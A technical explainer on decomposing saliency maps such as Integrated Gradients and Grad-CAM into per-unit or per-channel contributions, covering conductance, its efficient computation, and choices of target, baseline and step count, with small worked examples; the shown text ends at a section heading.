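# Splitting attribution maps such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM into the contributions of a network's internal features

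## What a saliency map shows and what it leaves out

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining a single output of a neural network. Each method starts from one input, such as a photograph, and one number the network computed from it, such as its score for "dog". It assigns each part of the input a share of that number. Plotting the shares over the photograph produces a heatmap called a saliency map, where the bright areas are the pixels that contributed most.

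A saliency map relates an image's pixels to the network's score. Between the two, the network has many learned detectors for edges, textures and parts of objects, and each detector carries some of the pixels' influence on the score. Splitting an attribution map means working out how much influence each detector carries and from which pixels, which divides the original heatmap into one heatmap per detector.

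### Inside an image classifier

A trained image classifier is a chain of functions, or layers:

$$f(x) = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1(x)$$

The first layer takes the pixels, each later layer takes the output of the layer before it, and the last layer returns a score for every class. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with zero.

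Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional, so each layer runs the same detectors at every position of the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on the image classifier GoogLeNet, pictures a layer's activations as a cube. Two axes of the cube are the position in the image, and the third is the list of detectors. A slice through the cube at one detector is called a channel, and it forms a small image of how strongly that detector responded at each position. GoogLeNet has several channels for floppy ears, which differ in how droopy and long the ears are and in what surrounds them.

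A classification network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods often explain a class's logit instead of its probability, because the probability also changes when another class's logit changes. The number chosen for explanation is called the target. The gradient of the target with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the target changes as the pixel's value increases, and one backward pass through the network computes this rate for every pixel.

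### Integrated Gradients

The simplest saliency map plots these gradients directly. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such maps as noisy. A more basic problem is that a gradient measures sensitivity at one point, and the score may be flat there even if the input matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a single-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

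Their remedy begins with a definition. An attribution for the output $F(x)$ is a list of numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of input $x_i$ relative to a baseline $x'$. The baseline stands for the absence of evidence. For images it is commonly an all-black picture. Integrated Gradients then follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and collects the gradients along the way. Let $g_i(\alpha)$ be the gradient of $F$ with respect to input $i$ at the point $(1 - \alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x$, which lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. The attribution of input $i$ is then:

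$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

The network receives the black image at $\alpha = 0$, the photograph at $\alpha = 1$, and dimmed versions of the photograph in between. The integral is the average gradient with respect to pixel $i$ over all these versions, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from the black image to the photograph. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is one half. The input changes by 2, so its attribution is $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$, which equals the whole change in the output.

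That agreement holds in general. Each small step along the path changes the output by the sum, over all inputs, of gradient times movement, so the steps together account for the full difference between the two ends:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value. For a translation system, whose output depends on its input much less regularly, they needed 100 to 1,000 points. They advise users to check that the attributions add up as completeness requires.

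Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs, which can depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. From a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients assigns each input one half. From a baseline of $(1, 0)$, it assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Both results satisfy completeness, but they describe changes from different starting points. The baseline also matters for photographs. If it is black, a perfectly black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if it belongs to a black eye that the network relied on.

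An Integrated Gradients map also depends on the path from the baseline to the image. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, trace the speckle in many of these maps to the straight-line path, which adds fine texture at the same rate as large shapes and so picks up erratic gradients early on. Their path adds the image's dominant structure first and produces cleaner maps with the same total attribution. Any split of an Integrated Gradients map by internal feature depends on the same baseline and path as the map itself.

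### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Integrated Gradients goes all the way back to the pixels. Grad-CAM stops at a layer inside the network, usually the last convolutional one, where the channels respond to large patterns such as object parts and still have a position in the image. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i, j)$ and $y^c$ for the logit of class $c$. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, first give every channel a weight, which is the gradient of the logit averaged over the channel's $Z$ positions:

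$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

They then multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together and set negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

A channel with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4 at some position adds 2 to the sum there. The ReLU keeps only evidence for the class, on the reasoning that negative positions probably belong to other objects. Without the ReLU, the maps located objects less well. For VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph.

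Grad-CAM is fast and widely used, but it is less exact than Integrated Gradients. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, observes that the step of averaging the gradients has no simple theoretical justification and is used because it gives good results. Averaging can also lose information. If a channel's gradient is positive in the left half of the image and equally negative in the right half, the channel gets a weight of zero and drops out of the map, regardless of what it contributed. The map's values also generally don't add up to the score. They do, up to a constant factor and before the ReLU, in networks that average each of the last channels over all positions and compute the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. For other networks, Sarpong and Commey treat the map as an attribution to an intermediate layer that is then enlarged, rather than as a complete division of the score among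 pixels.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*. The method starts with the class score at the output and passes it backwards one layer at a time. In the forward pass, neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ (its activation times a weight) to neuron $j$, whose total input is $z_j$. The method then divides $j$'s relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in the same proportions, so $i$ receives $R_{i \leftarrow j} = (z_{ij} / z_j) R_j$. The relevance of $i$ is the sum of what it receives from every such $j$. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The relevances in each layer therefore sum to the class score, a layer-by-layer form of completeness called conservation. Practical variants of the rule, which guard against division by very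 small numbers, satisfy conservation only approximately. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different relevances, since the rule depends on how each network is wired. This is a defect in an account of how outputs depend on inputs, but it matters less when the aim is to describe the inside of a particular network, because two such networks may well contain different detectors.

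### Where the evidence is and what it is

All three methods produce locations, and researchers can test whether they are right. Patch-flipping removes image patches in order of attributed importance and records how fast the target output falls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a pixel-level version of this test on 200 images. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM order lowered the probability of the predicted sign about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random. So the maps found regions that the network depended on, although their 14-by-14 grid was too coarse to separate adjacent fingers.

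A map can pass this test without showing what the network detected in the region. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The attribution map for the correct species marks the head as the most relevant part, above all the black eye and a red stripe. The map doesn't show whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape or both, and the same is true of the eye. Maps for other birds are little help, because they almost always mark the head or upper body, whatever the species.

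The second example from Achtibat and colleagues is more telling because the attribution maps match even though the network relied on different features. The network estimates a person's age group from a photograph of the face, and for three people of very different ages, the maps all mark the region around the eyes. The researchers used example images to interpret the detectors involved. They described large irises and round eyes for the person estimated to be 3 to 7, the visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for the person placed between 25 and 32, and mainly heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for the person over 60. Someone who saw only the three heatmaps would have had no reason to suspect these differences.

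This happens because a saliency map adds up the effects a pixel has through different features. A pixel on the flicker's red stripe can feed detectors for red, stripes and bird heads, all of which can affect the score, but the map shows only their total effect at that pixel. Achtibat and colleagues therefore describe an attribution map as a superposition of many decision processes inside the network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses its cube to make the same point, that a saliency map aggregates over all the channels at a position, so it can't show which of them mattered.

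A sharper saliency map still cannot separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and texture of a stripe. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a coarse Grad-CAM map finds the cat in a picture without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They multiply it by a finely detailed map from another method, guided backpropagation, and the product highlights stripes, pointed ears and eyes. Such detail can support a reasonable guess about what a network responds to. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside, and inferred that the network responds to the boundary. Guided backpropagation, however, has a poor record as evidence about a network. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which its maps looked much the same after the experimenters replaced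 the learned weights with random values.

The gap is narrower for text, where the inputs are words that already have meaning. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the phrase "how many" stood out in questions with numerical answers, which needed little further explanation. The method also showed that the name "charles" pushed the network towards yes-or-no answers, an odd dependence, but not how the network used the name. Their paper acknowledges at the end that it did not address "the logic employed by the network". Nine years later, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still lists the same limitation for this whole family of methods. They show where the evidence for a class is concentrated but do not break the network's internal activity into features that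 can be followed from image to image.

### A table of inputs and features

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) represents the missing information as a score for each pair of an input and an internal feature. Suppose a network computes features $h_1, \dots, h_K$ from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_P$, and then computes the output $y$ from those features. The method first attributes the output to the features, which gives each feature $k$ a score $R_k$, and then attributes each $R_k$ to the inputs. The resulting score $R_{pk}$ is the joint contribution of input $p$ and feature $k$. In the paper's example of a photograph that a network classifies as "basketball", one such score is the contribution of a particular pixel through the detection of the players' outfits.

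These numbers fill a table with one column per input and one row per feature. A network small enough to work out by hand shows how it behaves. Take three pixels with the values 1, 2 and 1, and two features, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3)$. Let the output be $y = h_1 - h_2$. The features have the activations 4 and 3, so the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and the basic relevance rule both lead to the same table:

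| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Sum of column | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Each column sums to the value of the ordinary attribution map at one pixel. Each row sums to the feature share, which is the part of the target that passes through one feature. Drawing a row over the image gives a component map.

Pixel 2 adds 2 to the output through the first feature and subtracts 2 through the second. These contributions cancel, so the pixel's value in the ordinary saliency map is zero. That value is correct in one sense, since setting the pixel to zero leaves the output at 1, but a reader of the map would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the pixel.

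These sums hold only under certain conditions. The whole table adds up to the output if the attribution method conserves its total at each of the two steps. For the columns to reproduce the ordinary map pixel by pixel, Chormai and colleagues need further assumptions about the network and the method. One requirement is that the features account for everything that passes from input to output. If a shortcut carries information around the chosen layer, part of the score is missing from the table, and the columns can differ from the map. For methods that use gradients, much of the split follows from the chain rule, which expresses the gradient of the target with respect to a pixel as a sum with one term per feature of a layer. Conductance, the version of this split for Integrated Gradients, keeps those terms separate.

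*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses the row sums. It groups channels into "modes" and draws a contribution map for each one. Summing a mode's map over all pixels gives that mode's contribution to the output.

The data determine the columns, but the analyst chooses the rows, which can be single neurons, whole channels, or learned combinations of channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* counts tens of thousands of neurons in GoogLeNet and finds even its hundreds of channels too many to display, so a usable table needs either fewer rows or a way to pick out the ones that matter. The rows also have no names, so even when the table shows how much channel 10 contributed at the bird's head, someone must still find out what channel 10 responds to.

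A feature's share can be compared with the result of ablation, which means switching off or resetting a unit and measuring how the output changes. The two agree in the small network above, where the second feature has a share of −3 and setting it to zero raises the output by 3, from 1 to 4. This is because the output is a weighted sum of the features. In a deep network, more nonlinear layers usually follow the chosen one, and removing one feature can change the effect of the others, so a feature's share can differ from the result of ablating it.

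## Splitting Integrated Gradients by hidden unit

The table of inputs and features follows directly from the Integrated Gradients formula. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) applies the chain rule inside the integral to split each input's attribution into the parts that flow through each hidden unit, and calls each part a conductance. The baseline, path and gradients stay the same, and conductance only sorts the gradients by the unit they pass through.

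### Inserting the chain rule

Pick one hidden layer with units $h_1, \dots, h_K$. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, write the network as $F(x) = G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the layer's activations from the input and $G$ computes the target from those activations. The chain rule then gives:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

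In each term, the first factor is the rate at which the target changes with unit $j$, and the second is the rate at which unit $j$ changes with input $i$. Putting this sum into the Integrated Gradients formula and moving it outside the integral splits the attribution of input $i$ into one piece per unit:

$$\text{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

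Both derivatives belong to the point that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input.

Summing an input's pieces over all units in a layer gives $\text{IG}_i$. A unit's total conductance, which is its feature share, is the sum of its pieces over all inputs. Because Integrated Gradients is complete, the total conductances of any one layer sum to the output difference $F(x) - F(x')$. Adding shares from two layers would count the same influence twice, since it passes through both.

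In a convolutional layer, a channel's conductance is the sum of the conductances of its units at all positions. Dhamdhere and colleagues drew channel-level conductance maps for GoogLeNet. A channel in an early layer had high conductance at patches of glare in two photographs, and one in a later layer had high conductance at red regions in two others.

### The same function with a different split

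A network with two inputs and two hidden units can show that the split depends on how a network computes its output. Let $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $F = h_1 - h_2$, with the input $(1, 1)$ and a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Both units are active along the whole path, so every gradient is constant and each integral reduces to a product. The conductance of the first input through $h_1$ is the change in the input, times the gradient of $F$ with respect to $h_1$, times the weight of $x_1$ in $h_1$, which gives $1 \times 1 \times 2 = 2$.

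| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $h_1$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Through $h_2$ | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second input's contributions along its two routes cancel, as pixel 2's did in the earlier table, so its attribution in the ordinary map $(1, 0)$ is zero.

When the inputs are not negative, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, and the output simplifies to $(2x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = x_1$. A network with the single unit $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and the output $F = h$ therefore computes the same output for these inputs. Its Integrated Gradients map is also $(1, 0)$, but its split has only one row, $(1, 0)$. Both splits are correct, because the first network uses the second input in its hidden units and cancels it in the output, while the second network never uses it.

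Sundararajan and colleagues objected that relevance propagation lacks implementation invariance. Their objection therefore also applies to the split by hidden unit. Integrated Gradients has this property because a function's gradient doesn't depend on how a network computes the function. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, so a split of one trained network may not carry over to another trained on the same data.

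Even the size of a share depends on the implementation. If the weight on $x_2$ is 100 in both units of the first network, the output is still $x_1$, but the total conductances become 102 and −101. A reader who saw only the first unit's share would think the unit very important to an output of 1, so large shares need to be read together with the shares that offset them.

Conductance can also hide cancellation between the unit and the output. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) extends the chain rule to one factor per layer, giving each complete path from an input through one unit in each layer its own score. Summing the scores of all paths through a hidden unit gives its conductance, and summing the scores of all paths from a pixel gives that pixel's Integrated Gradients value. In a small classifier of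 handwritten digits, the paper examines a unit in the first hidden layer that was strongly active on images of the digit 3 but had almost no net effect on the logit for 3. This could have been because its connections to that logit were weak, or because they were strong but cancelled out.

They computed the contributions of all 16,384 paths that lead from the unit to the logit through the next two layers. The individual positive and negative paths were about as strong as those to the logits for 8 and 9, on which the unit had a large net effect. So a low conductance is weak evidence that the rest of the network makes little use of a unit. A network with 784 inputs and 12 layers of 128 units has about $10^{28}$ paths, so Liu and colleagues search for only the strongest ones.

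### Computing the shares of a whole layer

Using the conductance formula directly takes a lot of computation, because it requires the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every pixel at every point on the path. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operations to their software. They found that the calculation scaled poorly, and they limited one of their experiments to 100 images.

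Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut for the total conductances. On the straight path, input $i$ has the value $x_i(\alpha) = x_i' + \alpha(x_i - x_i')$, so the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is the rate at which the input changes with $\alpha$. They write the factor in that form, move it inside the integral and sum over the inputs:

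$$\text{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j} \Big( \sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha} \Big)\, d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is simply the rate at which unit $j$'s activation changes as the input moves along the path:

$$\text{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The pixels have dropped out. What remains is an Integrated Gradients calculation on the upper part of the network, $G$, with the hidden activations as its inputs. The only difference is that the activations follow whatever curve they trace while the image brightens, instead of a straight line. Shrikumar and colleagues call this form Neuron Integrated Gradients. A program can compute it in four steps:

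1. Form the images $x^{(k)} = x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')$ for $k = 0, 1, \dots, n$.
2. Run the network on each image and record the activation $h_j(x^{(k)})$ of every unit in the layer.
3. For each image from $k = 1$ on, run a backward pass from the target to the layer, which gives the target's gradient with respect to every unit.
4. Multiply each unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous image, and add up the products over all the images.

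$$\text{Cond}^{\,j}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\Big|_{x^{(k)}} \big( h_j(x^{(k)}) - h_j(x^{(k-1)}) \big)$$

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, whatever the number of units, and the backward pass can stop at the hidden layer.

The shortcut gives only the row totals of the table, because it records how much each unit's activation changed but not which pixels changed it. Drawing a component map still requires the unit's derivatives with respect to the pixels. At each point on the path, a program can multiply the unit's activation by the target's gradient, hold that gradient fixed, and run a second backward pass from the product to the image. For a channel, it first sums these products over all positions, so one pass covers the channel. Each component map then takes roughly $n$ further backward passes. As *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations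 with Contribution Decomposition* points out, computing the complete table directly takes a backward pass for each hidden neuron at each step. Even with only one pass per channel at each step, a layer of 512 channels and a path of 50 steps would take 25,600 passes for a single photograph.

Computing all the shares first and drawing maps only for the units with the largest shares takes much less computation than drawing a map for every unit. This selection can miss a unit whose map has strong positive and negative areas that cancel when summed.

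Lundstrom and colleagues offer another way to reduce the computation when the analyst wants to know which units are responsible for a region that the Integrated Gradients map highlights, such as a face. Their method slightly changes only the pixels in that region at each point on the path, measures how much each unit's activation changes, and weights those changes by the target's gradients. This takes one extra forward pass per step and gives every unit's conductance from the region. They recommend using enough steps that the conductances from the region and from the rest of the image add up to the total from the fast formula. For a photograph of two traffic lights, they switched off the 1% of units with the highest conductance from the right-hand light, and the Integrated Gradients map shifted to the left-hand one.

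### The path through the hidden layer

On the straight path through the image, each pixel moves steadily from its baseline value to its final one, but Lundstrom and colleagues note that a hidden unit's activation may move back and forth. Suppose a unit's activation rises from 0 to 2 while the target's gradient with respect to it is 0.5, and then falls back to 0 while the gradient is 1. Its total conductance is $0.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 2 = -1$. This share is negative even though the unit's activation is 0 on both the black image and the photograph, and the target never decreases when the activation increases. The conductance correctly records what happened along the path, but it would be misleading as a description of the unit's role at the photograph itself.

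This also limits the theoretical case for conductance. Sundararajan and colleagues used an economics theorem about sharing a project's cost among its users to claim that only path methods satisfy a short list of axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the theorem assumes costs never fall as demand grows, whereas a network's output can fall as an input grows, and that paths that double back provide counterexamples to the claim. They restore the claim by adding an axiom that no input may receive a negative attribution if the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. A hidden path that doubles back can break that axiom, so the restored claim does not single out conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues claim only that their definition of conductance is mathematically natural, and otherwise support it by comparing it with other scores.

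A straight line through the space of activations would avoid the back-and-forth movement. The popular software library Captum includes this variant as "Layer Integrated Gradients". According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, it follows the straight line from the layer's activations at the baseline to its activations at the input. The unit in the example above would receive zero, because its activation is the same at both ends. Sarpong and Commey explain that two such results can both be complete because the total depends only on the endpoints, and the path between them affects only how that total is divided among units. However, there may be no image that produces the combinations of activations along the straight line. Its scores therefore don't divide among the pixels as conductance does, and the link to the original saliency map is lost.

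The names of these methods can be confusing. Captum's "Layer Conductance" is the total conductance of each unit, computed with the shortcut from Shrikumar and colleagues, and its "Neuron Conductance" is the component map of one unit. But Captum and Shrikumar and colleagues use the name "Neuron Integrated Gradients" for different quantities. Captum's version treats the unit's own activation as the target, so it shows which pixels drove the unit, regardless of whether the unit affected the class score. This map and the unit's conductance map agree, up to a constant factor, if the class score's gradient with respect to the unit is the same along the whole path. Otherwise the conductance map gives more weight to the parts of the path where the class score was more sensitive to the unit.

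Shrikumar and colleagues also say that their method inherits implementation invariance from Integrated Gradients, but this is true only in a restricted sense. Rewiring the network below or above the layer does not change the units' contributions, as long as each unit still computes the same function of the image and the target still depends on the units in the same way. This invariance does not cover the two networks that both computed $x_1$, because their units differ.

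### Three simpler scores

Conductance is harder to compute than a unit's activation, so Dhamdhere and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. Each alternative gives the wrong sign or size in some simple case.

The activation itself, the most obvious candidate, can't distinguish a unit that supports the class from one that opposes it, because it can't be negative after a ReLU. In the network with two units, the activations are 3 and 2, although the second unit lowers the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied a network that rates the sentiment of reviews and computed the conductances of its 256 filters on about 4,000 sentences. Almost every filter contributed to either positive or negative sentiment but not both, and the activations alone would not have separated the two groups.

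Multiplying a unit's activation by the target's gradient gives the score a sign, but the score is zero wherever the output has levelled off, as in a plain gradient map. In the example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a unit computes $y = 2x$ and the output is $\min(y, 1)$ (their paper prints a maximum by mistake). At $x = 1$, the activation is 2 and the output is 1, but the gradient is 0, so the score is 0. The score can also be too large. If $y = x$ and the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$, then at $x = 1.1$ the gradient is 1 and the score is 1.1, although the output is only 0.1. The sign can be wrong if the output rises along most of the path but is falling at the end.

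The third alternative, internal influence, comes from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. It is the average of the target's gradient with respect to a unit over some chosen set of inputs. If that set is the path from the baseline to the image, internal influence is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha$$

which is the fast formula for total conductance without the factor for the unit's movement. It therefore takes no account of how far the unit moved or in which direction. If $y = -x$ and the output is $y$, the output falls from 0 to −1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but the internal influence is +1.

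In each of these examples, the hidden layer has only one unit and the baseline is zero, so the unit's share should equal the whole change in the output:

| Unit and output | Change in output | Activation | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 2x$, output $\min(y, 1)$, $x = 1$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $y = x$, output $\max(y - 1, 0)$, $x = 1.1$ | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
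| $y = -x$, output $y$, $x = 1$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Internal influence can also have the wrong sign in trained networks. In the sentiment network, its average correlation with the effect of ablating a filter was −0.43, compared with 0.88 for conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the negative correlation by the factors that internal influence leaves out, one of which was mostly negative in that network.

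Leino and colleagues reject the standard behind this criticism. They distinguish attribution, the amount of the target that belongs to a unit, from influence, the target's sensitivity to the unit, and they see no reason why sensitivities should add up to the output. They also point to game theory, where only one of two established indices of voting power satisfies completeness, and the better choice depends on how independent the participants are. Another advantage of their measure is that the analyst can average over real images of a class, whereas conductance always relies on dimmed images that the network may never have been trained on.

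This is a fair defence of internal influence for a different question, such as which unit to adjust to change the output. But internal influence doesn't help divide up an existing attribution map, because its pieces don't add up to the map. The product of gradient and activation takes less compute and is sometimes enough. If the target is a weighted sum of the units in the chosen layer, the gradients are constant, and a unit's conductance is its weight times the change in its activation from the baseline. The product then gives the same result if the unit's activation at the baseline is zero.

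### Choosing the target

The hidden units' shares add up to the change in whichever output is chosen as the target. Dhamdhere and colleagues used the logit of the top-scoring class in their image experiments. The probability of that class also depends on the other classes' logits, and it levels off early. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) ran GoogLeNet on thirty photographs dimmed to various degrees. For most of the photographs, the probability of the top class had stopped rising by a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the activations of the intermediate layers levelled off too, so it is still necessary to follow the path when the target is the logit.

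Attributing a single logit can still credit a unit that has no effect on the decision. If a unit adds the same amount to every class's logit, the probabilities don't change. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the unit's average contribution across all classes.

Another option is to explain the difference between two classes' scores. Leino and colleagues examined why VGG-16 classified a photograph as "sports car". For the sports car score alone, the two most influential units in one layer responded to a wheel and the side of the car. For the sports car score minus the convertible score, the most influential unit responded to the hard top, which distinguishes the two classes. With conductance, subtracting one class's table from the other's, entry by entry, gives the table for this comparison, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

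Studies of language models often use targets of this kind. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, hid the verb of a sentence and explained the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".

### Choosing the baseline

A change of baseline can also hide cancellation. If the earlier two-unit network keeps the input $(1, 1)$ but takes $(0, 1)$ as its baseline, the output at the baseline is still 0, so the difference to explain is still 1. But the second input no longer changes between baseline and input, so its column becomes zero and the total conductances change from 3 and −2 to 2 and −1. The second input's cancelling routes disappear from the table, although the network is the same.

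Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys no signal. The second condition is necessary because someone could alter a photograph imperceptibly until its score for a class fell to zero, and attributions relative to that image would partly reflect the alteration. For photographs, they accept either a black image or random noise, but black tends to give cleaner edges.

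Black does not always seem to be the best baseline. Kim and colleagues tested ordinary Integrated Gradients with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a score where higher is better. It scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

The choice of baseline is less obvious for text. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) applied Neuron Integrated Gradients to a model that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query, and they chose a baseline by experiment. For 1,000 inputs, they measured the gap between the probabilities of "relevant" and "non-relevant", which should be zero for a neutral baseline. The gap was 1 for the original texts. Replacing all the word vectors with zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues favour for text, reduced it only to 0.67.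 Replacing every word with the filler token that pads short texts reduced it to 0.21, and replacing only the words of the query had no effect. Vast and colleagues chose the fully padded text, although it still left some signal. Lu and colleagues used the vector of BERT's mask token, reasoning that it carries no information.

A baseline can also be a second meaningful input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares "The parents" with "The parent" to find the neurons that make a language model choose "are" over "is". It uses a variant that moves each neuron's activation directly from its value on one input to its value on the other. A neuron with the same activation on both inputs scores zero, even if the model couldn't form a sentence without it. This baseline is therefore useful for isolating grammatical number, but wrong for finding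 what the model relies on in general.

When no single baseline is convincing, the analyst can average attributions over several. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews methods that do this, including one that draws its baselines from the training data. The hidden units' conductances can also be averaged, because conductances from different baselines are all contributions to the same output. The averaged conductances add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baselines.

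### Choosing the number of steps

The number of steps varies widely in published work. Arora and colleagues used 10 for their language model. *XU-RS* (2026), another study of language models, used 512 for most of its baselines and 2,048 for five difficult ones. More steps do not always justify the longer running time. When Shrikumar and colleagues went from 10 steps to 100 on a digit classifier, the running time roughly doubled, from 564 to 1,083 seconds, but the agreement with ablation stayed almost the same.

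The usual check is to compare the sum of the attributions with the output difference. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth functions, the gap between the two equals the numerical error in the integral for the total. The check is therefore a sound test of the total, but errors in the individual attributions can cancel. In the network with the output $\min(y, 1)$, five equal steps give the unit a conductance of 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 steps give 0.96. If we add a second unit that is identical except that its effect on the output has the opposite sign, the output difference is 0 and five steps give conductances of 0.8 and −0.8. The gap is then exactly 0, although each conductance is off by a fifth. For a split, it is safer to double the number of steps and see whether the individual shares and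 maps change.

The placement of the steps also matters. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error that grows with the square of each step's length and with how fast the gradient changes within that step. It therefore places more points where the gradient changes quickly. In a network like GoogLeNet, most of the change in the output occurs while the image is still very dark, and ten evenly spaced steps would put only two points in that part of the path.

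## Splitting Grad-CAM by channel

Grad-CAM takes far less computation to split than Integrated Gradients, because its formula is already a sum with one term per channel. Before the final ReLU, the map is $\sum_k C^k$, where

$$C^k_{ij} = \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

Each $C^k$ is a small heatmap on the layer's grid, and its sum over all positions could serve as the channel's feature share. Grad-CAM already computes both factors, so the split needs no extra passes through the network.

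The class affects $C^k$ only through the single number $\alpha^c_k$. Each term therefore keeps the pattern of the channel's activations, or inverts it if the weight is negative, as Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. For example, a channel that responds to ears produces the same picture for "dog" as for "cat", apart from its scale and sign.

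### When the channel shares add up to the score

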